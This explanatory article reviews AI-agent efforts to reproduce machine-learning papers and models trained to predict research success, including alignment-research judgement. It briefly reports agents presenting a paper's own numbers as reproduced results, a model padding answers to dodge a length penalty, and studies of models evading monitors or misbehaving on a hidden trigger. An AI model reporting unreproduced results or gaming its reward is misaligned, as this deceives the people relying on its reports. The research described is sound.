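The third group, a company called SAI, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation, or 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded SAI. Its business is reviewing research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses problems.

SAI's system reads a paper, downloads its code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the output with the published results. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 of the 168 papers had open code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper.

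News accounts agree that SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight, but they disagree about how many papers these counts are out of. 机器之心 gives the total as the 105 reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives it as the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. If the 92 are among the 105, both can be right only if SAI reproduced no more than 40% of the claims in each of the other 13 papers. If those 13 were like the 92, the chance of that would be about one in 400.

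The total of 92 is more likely to be right, because 程 also states the condition that produced it. The choice of total makes little difference, since eight papers are 8.7% of 92 and 7.6% of 105. Dividing by all 168 would give 4.8%, but that would treat papers SAI never reran as if they had failed. 程 also says that 58 of the 92 papers can no longer be reproduced. Those are the papers in which SAI reproduced at most 40% of the claims, so several claims may have held in some of them.

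SAI found many of the same problems as earlier studies of released code, including missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and results that didn't match. For example, one paper presented a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither that model nor a script to calculate the scores.

The other paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, or weights. But the authors had trained 6.31% in the model they released, about eight times as many. For a model with seven billion parameters, that would be 442 million instead of 54 million. The method may still be as accurate as the paper reports, but training so few parameters was its main selling point. The authors might have uploaded the wrong version. If so, it matters which version produced the accuracy figures, because a method that scores well when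 it trains 6.31% of a model may not score as well when it trains 0.77%.

### Why the rates differ

| | AuditOwl | ICML challenge | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 from NeurIPS 2025 | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | 168 from ICML 2026 |
| Who chose them | The researchers, at random | The participants | The conference, for oral presentation |
| What agents did | Compared the paper with its code | Tested claims, with new code if necessary | Ran the released materials |
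| Result | Code found for every traced result in 8% | One claim verified in 51%, all claims in 12% | Over 80% of claims reproduced in eight papers |
| Cost | "Reasonable", according to Iversen and colleagues | $20 in credit for each of up to 750 participants | Median of about $8,900 for a full rerun |

Suppose the birdsong paper makes ten claims. An agent reproduces three, gets numbers that contradict another three, and can't test the other four because they need hardware it doesn't have. SAI would score this paper at 30%. In the ICML challenge, it would be among the 51% of papers with a verified claim and the 23% with a falsified or contested one, but not the 12% that reproduced in full. AuditOwl would look for the code behind the ten claims and might find all of it.

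The challenge's 51% is the figure most comparable to the 86% and 33% that Gundersen's team found for papers with and without released code, because that team also needed only one success per paper. But Gundersen's team stopped at 40 hours per paper, while a contestant could stop whenever the agent had enough for a verdict.

SAI also calculated a score that leaves out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware. For the birdsong paper, this score would be three out of six, or 50%. For the real papers, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, depending on the minimum number of testable claims. If a typical paper resembles these medians, roughly a third of its claims went untested. In the median paper with at least three testable claims, more than half of the remaining claims still failed, so limited computing power explains only part of the low score.

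Full reruns are too expensive for most readers. SAI's estimate of $8,900 is for repeating a whole paper at Google Cloud's public prices, and SAI may have spent less than that. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost almost $2.2 million. Rerunning all 105 would therefore cost at least $4 million. The contest's credits totaled at most $15,000, or about $7 for each paper that participants examined, though many participants probably also spent their own money.

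Small budgets force agents to run smaller experiments, which may not test the claim. In the ICML challenge, some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so an agent that stopped after a few hundred steps could have reported that the claim held when a longer run would have refuted it. A failure at small scale is also hard to interpret if the claim is that the method helps only large models.

The exercises also treated unavailable models differently. Four of the papers that SAI examined depend on models that their providers have withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Hugging Face let contestants replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class, as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution, and counted this as a full reproduction. Replacing the model tests whether the conclusion holds for another model. That may be more useful to a reader who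 wants to apply the method, but it doesn't show whether the original numbers were right.

Verification rates also depend on which papers are chosen. Contestants earned nothing for an inconclusive attempt, so they had reason to choose papers whose claims an agent could settle quickly. The two highest-scoring contestants published 715 logbooks between them, more than a tenth of the total. One got 91% of claims verified and the other 83%. These rates are about three times SAI's median for papers from the same conference, but the contestants had picked their papers from thousands.

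### Logbooks that did not test the paper

Some logbooks in the contest have almost nothing to do with the papers they are supposed to reproduce. One paper is about recommending AI agents to users, and one of its claims is that a recommender trained on its dataset also works on an agent marketplace outside that dataset. Ighomena, a participant in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a language model five problems from the maths test MATH-500, and it solved four. Ighomena called this score "directionally consistent" with the paper's claim, while labelling the test toy-scale.

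For a paper on PipeSD, a system that speeds up language models by dividing the work between a local device and a data centre, Ighomena used ten problems from the same maths test. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 70% of them. For a paper on detecting deception in trained models, Ighomena used five problems, and the model solved 40%. Ighomena estimated that the first logbook would earn four points and the second would earn two.

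Neither test ran the paper's method. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have solved the same maths problems whether PipeSD made models faster, slower or no different, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim (its likelihood ratio is 1). Labelling such a test "toy" doesn't help, because a toy test should be a smaller version of the paper's experiment, and this was a different experiment.

An agent can also call a claim falsified without running an experiment. *Falsification logbook*, from the account of a participant called ProCreations, marks all six claims of a paper on a benchmark called REL as false. The agent did not run any models and spent a few seconds recalculating figures from the paper's own tables. For example, the paper states that performance on one group of questions drops by 45% as they become more complex, but the recalculated drop is 26.13 percentage points, or 35.19% of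 the starting score.

This is a useful check of whether a paper's numbers agree with each other. If the recalculation is right, the authors should correct the 45%. But if a 26-point drop is 35% of the starting score, performance fell from about 74% to about 48%, so the questions did become much harder for the models. The main finding could easily still hold after this correction. Under the contest's rules, the six falsifications would still earn 12 points, as many as a full rerun of the benchmark that confirmed all six claims.

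A reader who finds a logbook for a paper should therefore look at the experiment before the verdict. The agent should have run the paper's method, or a close reimplementation, at a scale where the claim is supposed to hold. The reader should also be able to say what result would have counted against the claim.

### Agents that reach different verdicts

Even careful attempts can disagree. An unnamed commenter on a post by ProCreations, the contest's runner-up, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files and found 405 claims in 240 papers that were marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. That is close to Abid's count of 242 papers with conflicting results. The true rate of disagreement must be higher than 11%, because papers with only one logbook could not produce a conflict.

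Another participant had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified. One of these was a corollary, a mathematical result that follows from a theorem. It covers a range of values for a quantity α, including the endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint in 60 versions of the network and found that the corollary failed there. Another participant's agent tested four smaller values, where the corollary held. It also found a failure at 0.66, just below the endpoint, but attributed this to slow convergence and reported the claim as verified.

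The same language model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook on the evidence in that logbook, without comparing the two to decide which was right. As the commenter put it, "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". Here the falsification is the better test if the calculation is correct, because one counterexample refutes a general statement that four successes can't prove. The authors might still be able to repair the corollary by excluding the endpoint.

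Abid reports that later review disproved some of the falsifications. In one case described by Dong and colleagues, the agent had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew the claim that the paper's result was wrong. If one time is in seconds and the other in milliseconds, two equal times appear to differ by a factor of a thousand. A reader who sees a difference that large should suspect the comparison before the paper.

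In their audit of the STAI-X conference, Dong and colleagues tested an agent's consistency by running the same check three times on 39 tables and figures from ten papers. The agent decided that the authors needed to clarify or repair 22 of them the first time, 25 the second and 21 the third. Its judgements may have varied more than these totals did, because it may have picked different tables and figures each time.

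The agents also asked for a clarification or repair less often when authors gave them more information. They did so in 58% of the checks when they had a checklist in which the authors explained how to reproduce each result and what limited it, and in 72% when the checklist was blank. Some of this drop is an improvement, since the authors had explained why certain results couldn't be reproduced in full.

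But following the authors' instructions could also cause an agent to miss an error. For one table, the authors had said to assemble the numbers from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did only that. One agent without it traced the numbers back to the datasets, inspected the code that had generated them, and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The table reproduced perfectly, so an agent that followed the instructions had no reason to look further.

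Human reviewers caught some of the agents' mistakes. After the authors had responded to the 20 problems raised at STAI-X, the agent recommended keeping five open. Human reviewers closed two of these without hearing more from the authors. In one case, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was in another part of the code. Dong and his co-authors also cite SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark on which agents sometimes gave the paper's own numbers as their results when missing files had prevented them from reproducing anything. An agent's agreement with the paper is therefore convincing only if the logbook shows the run that produced the numbers.

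These problems affect verdicts on claims more than they affect findings like AuditOwl's. Two people who look at the same line of code will usually agree that it differs from the paper. To agree that a claim has failed, they must also agree on what the claim means, which experiment would test it fairly and how close the numbers have to be. An agent can get any of these wrong, and its mistakes would mislead anyone who used the verdicts to train agents to replicate papers.

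### What the exercises leave out

The published results of these exercises are mostly totals. They don't break down papers' success rates by features a reader can see, such as several seeds, a control or a well-tuned baseline, so they give no likelihood ratios for those features.

SAI's figures come closest. Its median score stayed between 28% and 30% whether it included papers with at least one, three or five testable claims. But the three groups consist largely of the same papers, so the steady median is weak evidence that the number of claims doesn't matter. If 92 of the 105 papers had at least five claims, leaving out the other 13 could hardly change the median. Selection for oral presentation is another visible feature, but SAI did not check ordinary papers for comparison. Comparing its scores with the contest's wouldn't help, because the two exercises used different rules.

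The contest's logbooks are public, so someone could record the features of all 2,226 papers and compare them with the verdicts. Wrong verdicts would make good signs look weaker than they are. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 replicating papers averaged their results over several seeds, compared with 40 of 100 that did not replicate, a ratio of 2. If agents gave the wrong verdict on one paper in five in each group, the 100 papers they marked as replicating would include 80 that do and 20 that don't. Of those 100 papers, 72 would have averaged their results, compared with 48 of the 100 marked as failures, so the measured ratio would be 1.5.

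Agents' errors are harder to correct for when they depend on the paper feature being studied. If agents fail more often when files are missing, released code will seem to predict whether a claim is true when it may only predict whether an agent can test it. The participants also chose their own papers and may have favoured those with code. A better study would pick papers at random, as Iversen and colleagues did, have several agents test each claim independently, and ask people to resolve conflicting results before anyone compared the papers' features.

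## Training models to predict which research will succeed

Researchers can train a model on many papers with known outcomes, called labels, instead of measuring the value of each visible feature separately. The model learns which features help predict the labels, so it learns to recognise sound results only if sound results tend to get better labels.

| Label | What the model learns to predict | How an unsound result can get a good label |
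|---|---|---|
| Replication outcome | Whether a repeat will find the same effect | The repeat has the same flaw as the original |
| Benchmark score | Which of two methods will report the higher score | Test questions leaked into the training data |
| Users' complaints | What will go wrong for people who use the code | The code runs, but the explanation is wrong |
| Citations | Which paper other researchers will cite more | Researchers cite it without checking it |
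| Journal | How prestigious the journal will be | Reviewers like the question and miss an error |

Verdicts from AI agents could be a cheap substitute for human replications, but a model trained on those verdicts would also learn to repeat the agents' mistakes.

### Replication outcomes

Psychologists and economists have the best supply of labels for whether a study replicated, because they have repeated hundreds of published studies on new data. They have also measured how well people can predict the results of these replications. One method is a prediction market, in which participants trade shares that pay out if a study replicates, so the share price is an estimate of the probability that it will.

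*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects. Their prediction markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications, according to Twardy (2021), who led a later market project. These appear to be the 103 attempts behind Nanda's figures on p-values. By those figures, a rule that predicts success only for p-values of 0.005 or less would be right 74% of the time when it predicts success and 72% of the time when it predicts failure, or about 73% overall, which matches the markets.

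Twardy noted that simple models based on p-values or on a paper's text do nearly as well as prediction markets but make different predictions. He thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible. But a simple rule can fail on a new sample. The blog Replication Index applied a p-value rule to 41 studies from two early markets, and the rule was right about 18 of 22 studies in one market but only 8 of 19 in the other.

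In 2020, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published an early model that uses a paper's text to predict whether its findings will replicate. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* reports that deep learning on an article's text alone has predicted with 68% accuracy whether a replication would find a significant effect. Youyou and colleagues later trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers.

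Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in that model's training data, a possible source of leakage. They also found that its predictions were correlated with language style, which does not cause a result to replicate. Style could still help predict replication if careful researchers write differently, but other researchers can copy their style. They would have a reason to if the scores affected funding, reviewing or hiring. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* notes that beliefs about replicability can already influence all three.

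The largest test of people and machines so far is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared markets with repliCATS, in which small groups discuss a claim before estimating its chance of replicating. Checked against 37 replications, the markets had a median accuracy of 73% and repliCATS 68%, and both had an AUC of 0.76. With only 37 studies, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is too large to tell which method is better. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it uses the best-performing measure for each method.

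*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) describes three AI systems that did much worse. They could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. The researchers had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, because they had many assessments but few replication outcomes. The systems learned something about how experts' estimates are distributed, but this did not help them predict replications.

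A model can also look accurate without distinguishing between papers. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied markets that combine people with trading programs. According to a review on PREreview, the market with only programs predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate. If 20 of them had replicated, it would have been 67% accurate while missing all 10 failures.

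A public contest has since shown some progress. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gave teams the text of each claim, its p-value and effect size where available, and hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. The organisers scored the forecasts with

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every claim scores 0.25. In the first round, ten teams made forecasts for 132 claims, and all of them did worse than 0.25.

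The organisers then released the first-round outcomes for training. In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams scored below 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The abstract of *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. That is still below the 0.76 that people reached in SCORE, though on different claims. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider such forecasts a realistic solution.

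The extra training data may have taught the models what makes a claim replicable, or only what was typical of the claims in this contest. Testing on claims from another source can help distinguish these possibilities. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes the third round, which used health research from another project, but its 41 scored claims are too few to measure a small improvement precisely.

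It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to machine learning, where papers often report no p-value. Raff's 255 attempts to reproduce papers provide one of the largest sets of human replication labels in the field, but the labels mostly measure whether he could rebuild a method from its description.

### Experimental results

Machine learning has a much larger supply of benchmark scores. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) collected them from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their scores. ICLR 2026 lists the paper under the title *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*.

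Each example consists of a research goal, descriptions of two methods, and a label marking which method scored higher. A language model wrote the descriptions from the papers, leaving out results, names and dates. Two methods could form a pair only if their scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that benchmark. Mule and colleagues kept 869 of the resulting 11,488 pairs for testing. They checked the test descriptions by hand and corrected or removed those with errors (about 8%) and those that were incomplete (4%).

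The model was given each test pair twice, once in each order, and its answer counted as correct only if it picked the right method both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it. GPT-5, which had no special training, scored 61.1%. The trained model scored 71% on the closest pairs and about 85% on the others.

Mule and colleagues tested several shortcuts that the model could have learned:

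- **Order:** the trained models picked the same method in both orders more than 85% of the time.
- **Wording:** rewriting the description of the better method hardly changed the accuracy.
- **Length:** they compared pairs in which the longer description won with pairs in which it lost, and conclude that the models do not depend on length.
- **Recency:** on the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer method had won.

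The descriptions contained no dates, but a model can often estimate a method's age from its components. Mule and colleagues reply that newer ideas are often better, so preferring them is partly justified. But that preference would not help someone choose between two ideas proposed today. Scoring a rule that always picks the newer method, to see how close it comes to 77.1%, would be a useful control.

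The model also lost its lead over GPT-5 outside language processing. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best version of the trained model reached 49.1%. These pairs were probably harder, because they included methods with nearly equal scores, but that affected GPT-5 too. Much of what the model learned from the training pairs may therefore apply only to language benchmarks.

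The result was better on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected in a different way, where one of Mule's models scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1, which could look up related papers but had not been trained on the task. That is a weak baseline, because Wen and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to make such predictions.

Some of the models also explained their choices, which were correct about 71% of the time. Training rewarded the correct choice and the right format, but not the quality of the explanation. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before choosing. Another sometimes wrote that a method was better because it was more recent. So a plausible explanation may not show how the model reached its answer.

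Even perfect accuracy on this task would not show that the model can tell which methods are really better, because the labels are published scores. If a method scored well because its designers tuned it on the test data, the model is still marked correct for ranking it highly. The websites also list few of the ideas that failed and never became papers, so a model that ranks published methods well might do worse on a list of untested proposals.

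### Users' complaints

People who try to use released code often report problems on GitHub, in public messages called issues. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used these messages to test AI agents, though others could also use them for training. They collected 7,553 issues about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. (They say they started from 12,686 accepted papers, but the counts in their table add up to 12,920. The error doesn't affect the results.)

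An agent read each paper and its code and listed the problems users were likely to run into. It could not run the code, go online or see the issues users had reported. If the authors had already dealt with an issue, the agent saw the code as it was just before the user reported it. A language model then compared the ten problems the agent considered most likely with the reported issues.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, came close to at least one real complaint for 89.7% of the ICLR papers. But a close match could mean, for example, that the agent predicted a missing file and the user had complained about a different missing file. The agent identified the actual problem for 59.7% of the papers:

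| ICLR 2026 papers | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all complaints found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one complaint found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Papers with every complaint found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

Some related matches may come from generic guesses, since many projects lack trained weights or evaluation instructions. Comparing each list with the complaints about a different paper could measure this. If half of those papers also had a match, the 89.7% would be much less impressive.

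Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of only 3.5%. They measured it by giving the agent code in which the authors had fixed a known problem and checking whether the agent still reported that problem, so the rate doesn't count false alarms about other problems. Better evidence comes from 89 papers that each had a single complaint, which the agent's top prediction did not match. The researchers looked at the code and found concrete evidence of a plausible problem in all 89 cases. Users may have fixed these problems themselves or never reached them.

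The agent was best at predicting incomplete or mismatched set-ups, which account for more than half of the complaints. It was worse at predicting crashes late in a run and wrong results that appear without an error message. Both often show up only when someone runs the code, and the wrong results matter most for deciding whether to believe a paper.

Complaints are a poor label for how trustworthy a paper is, because projects with more users get more complaints. A broken project may get none if nobody has tried it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReproRepo cannot show whether an agent can tell a good project from a bad one, because it includes only papers with at least one complaint. Each check costs only $1.26 on average, though, so authors could use such an agent to find missing files before they publish.

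### Citations

Citations are available for almost every paper, which makes them an attractive label. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them in a three-step process to train one model to judge papers and another to propose ideas.

They first built 720,341 examples from 2.1 million papers. Each example pairs two papers from the same field and about the same time, one of which had significantly more citations than the other. Matching the papers by field and time stops the model from simply favouring large fields or older papers.

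They then trained the judge with GRPO, the same algorithm as in the experiments with random rewards. The model reads both titles and abstracts and writes several answers, each with its reasoning and a choice. An answer earns 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose three of four answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four are right, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

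Finally, they used the judge to reward a second model, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so one that beats two of three others gets 2/3. GRPO then makes the second model more likely to write ideas that the judge picks. Training takes less compute because nobody has to test the ideas, but nothing corrects the judge when it picks a bad one.

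The best judge model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training and outperformed the judge in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. The judge also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the papers it had trained on.

To check whether the judge had merely learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics, Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs linked to the same faculty member and on pairs about similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The judge also predicted which papers got higher review scores at ICLR (88.5%) and more attention online (86.3%). This shows that it learned something general about what people like, but none of these tests checked whether the papers' results were true.

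The evidence about the second model is weaker. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the training rewards came from a judge that had not been trained on citations, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore did not depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether any of them would work.

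Results were much less encouraging on a smaller benchmark, TastyBench. Models read a summary of the method in each of 38 reinforcement learning papers, then predict how the papers rank by how quickly they gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did this poorly. TastyBench's papers were all on similar subjects and had at least 20 citations each, whereas Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in citations. Models may be able to tell a very influential paper from an obscure one without being able to rank a list of reasonable projects.

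Citations measure influence, and a false or misleading result can be influential. For example, the widely cited 2017 paper on metric learning made an unfair comparison. Citations may still have some connection with truth, since Raff found that papers he could reimplement were cited at a higher rate.

Suppose the more cited paper is the sounder one in 60% of pairs. A judge that predicts citations perfectly would then pick the sounder paper 60% of the time. If a judge has 82.7% accuracy and its errors have nothing to do with soundness, it would do so only 57% of the time:

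0.827 × 0.6 + 0.173 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57

More training on citations could raise this to a hypothetical 60% but no further. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure for machine learning papers.

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They don't claim that their judge detects false results. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure, that some important papers gain recognition late, and that their checks cannot remove every bias. They say such systems should assist human judgement, not replace it.

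### Journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They used journals' decisions as labels instead. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, and models learned to predict the tier of a paper's journal from a short description of the paper's question and theory.

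In management research, they compared the models with people on 120 descriptions, 30 from each tier:

| Who predicted the tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The trained model had an advantage over the editors because it had learned from 4,479 examples labelled with the same tiers it had to predict. The editors had experience but no such practice, and only about three of them voted on each description. Their 41.6% score also excludes 31 descriptions on which the vote was tied.

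The frontier models are better at comparing papers than their low score suggests. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, so they could not have scored above 75% even if they had ranked every paper correctly. When Gong and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two descriptions, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from learning where the boundaries between tiers are.

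The models may also have learned which subjects each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue that the models did not rely on such surface cues, because models without the training scored close to chance. But those models may have scored poorly because they didn't know which subjects go with which tier, which the training would teach. In another test, Gong and colleagues shortened the descriptions, removing much of the detail. The trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model had depended heavily on the longer format.

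Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit, and they warn that a model could inherit a preference for incremental research. They suggest using the models to sort submissions, with people deciding the uncertain cases. The tenth of predictions about which the models were most confident averaged 94.6% accuracy, but this only measures how well they predict the journal. *Merit or networks?* (2026) uses an evaluator trained on journal tiers to study what determines where papers are published, and acknowledges that this is partly circular because the evaluator's scores reflect past placements.

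The descriptions also leave out the methods and results, so these models can't evaluate whether a finding is true. A description of the birdsong paper would be the same whether or not the group had run the control, so the model would predict the same tier either way.

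## Whether models can judge alignment research

Models trained on citations or journal decisions can learn from a great many labels. Alignment research has few labels of any kind, and AI laboratories increasingly want models to do this research. The reason, according to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is that if AI speeds up its own development, people may not keep pace with the risks unless AI also does safety research. A model that does research has to decide which project to start, which controls to run and whether to believe the result.

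A program can check some research outcomes, such as whether new code runs faster, but much of alignment research has no such check. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which depends on working out what a model believes and intends. They therefore used experienced researchers' opinions as labels.

### Which proposals researchers prefer

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which came out of Anthropic's research fellowship in August 2026, tests whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals to answer questions it had mostly worked out from 93 proposals by human researchers. One proposal is to study whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system if it can observe side effects such as delays.

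Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair. Before the discussions, the researcher agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, which is about chance. Afterwards, the researcher agreed with them 68% of the time after reporting strong confidence, but no more often than chance otherwise.

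The benchmark keeps a preference only if a researcher held it with strong confidence after discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. No proposal can appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels.

The 77% estimate could be too low or too high. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took the two scores from different people, which they think makes the estimate slightly too low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. But if they chose their filters because those filters gave the highest agreement, 77% could be too high, just as tuning on test data inflates a score. Two of the ten researchers also supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with those two.

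### How uncertain 60% is

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, or 55 of the 92 pairs. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 5.1 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would get 55 or more pairs right about 4% of the time. But if 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one of them did this well. The 19 models averaged 52%.

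The true uncertainty is larger because some pairs share proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs that include none of these four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers scored about 70%, which is inside Fable 5's interval of 48% to 74%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so the same luck could affect both.

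The models' explanations also suggest that they often made the mistake of picking whichever proposal better answered the question behind it, although their instructions said not to focus on this. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised five models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points, which is only about three pairs per model.

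In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. A team member agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

The newest model in the comparison dates from July 2026. Nobody seems to have published TASTE scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so 60% may no longer be the best score.

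TASTE measures preferences between proposals. It does not measure whether results replicate, because nobody carried out the 50 projects. A researcher may rightly prefer an important project whose result later turns out to be wrong. A model with a perfect score would help researchers choose projects but might still be unable to tell a sound alignment paper from a flawed one.

Preferences formed in a few minutes may not reliably identify good projects. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by a language model in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team thinks this partly shows that models can write good proposals and partly reflects the limits of quick human review.

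### Predicting the missing experiments

Published papers can also be used to test research judgement. In a 2026 experiment described on LessWrong, researchers tested whether models could "autocomplete" safety research. They showed seven models only the main finding from each of four recent alignment papers and asked which experiments should come next. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the proposals with the experiments in the papers. A proposal counted as a match only if it varied or controlled the same thing as the original experiment.

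When each model made 64 proposals per paper, the models together proposed all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another, 7 of 9 in a third and only 2 of 7 in the last. The last paper is about a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. The model behaves well on standard test questions but can behave badly when a question mentions the sea. The five experiments from this paper that no model proposed were about inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it won't learn to misbehave without being told.

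The models could have good judgement and still not suggest these experiments, because a paper contains only some of the experiments that would have tested its claim well. They did suggest other sensible ones, such as making the fish recipes harmless and the rest poisonous.

Allowing 64 proposals per paper also makes the task much easier than real research, where someone may have the time and money for only four experiments and need a model that puts the best ones first. GPT-5.5 found about 21 of the 36 hidden experiments, but it needed 256 proposals in total. When it was limited to four proposals per paper, or 16 in total, it found about seven.

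A commenter pointed out an error in the first figure, which showed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper that came out that December. The commenter added that the researchers should have been suspicious when a small model appeared to have memorised a paper that the much larger Fable 5 had not. The researchers had asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and Haiku had probably just answered yes. They accepted the correction and ran another check, in which no model could name any of that paper's authors.

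The commenter then concluded that the error did not invalidate the main results. The researchers had left Haiku and one other model out of the combined total for that paper, so the 7 of 9 figure may be slightly too low. The commenter was more worried about the small number of papers and samples. The commenter needed only two dates to find the error, but had to know how the researchers had used the memorisation check to judge its importance.

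### Training an agent to replicate figures

Replication offers a label that depends less on opinion. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the laboratory Inherent used replication to train an agent called Faraday. Their task set, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 well-known papers. For each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

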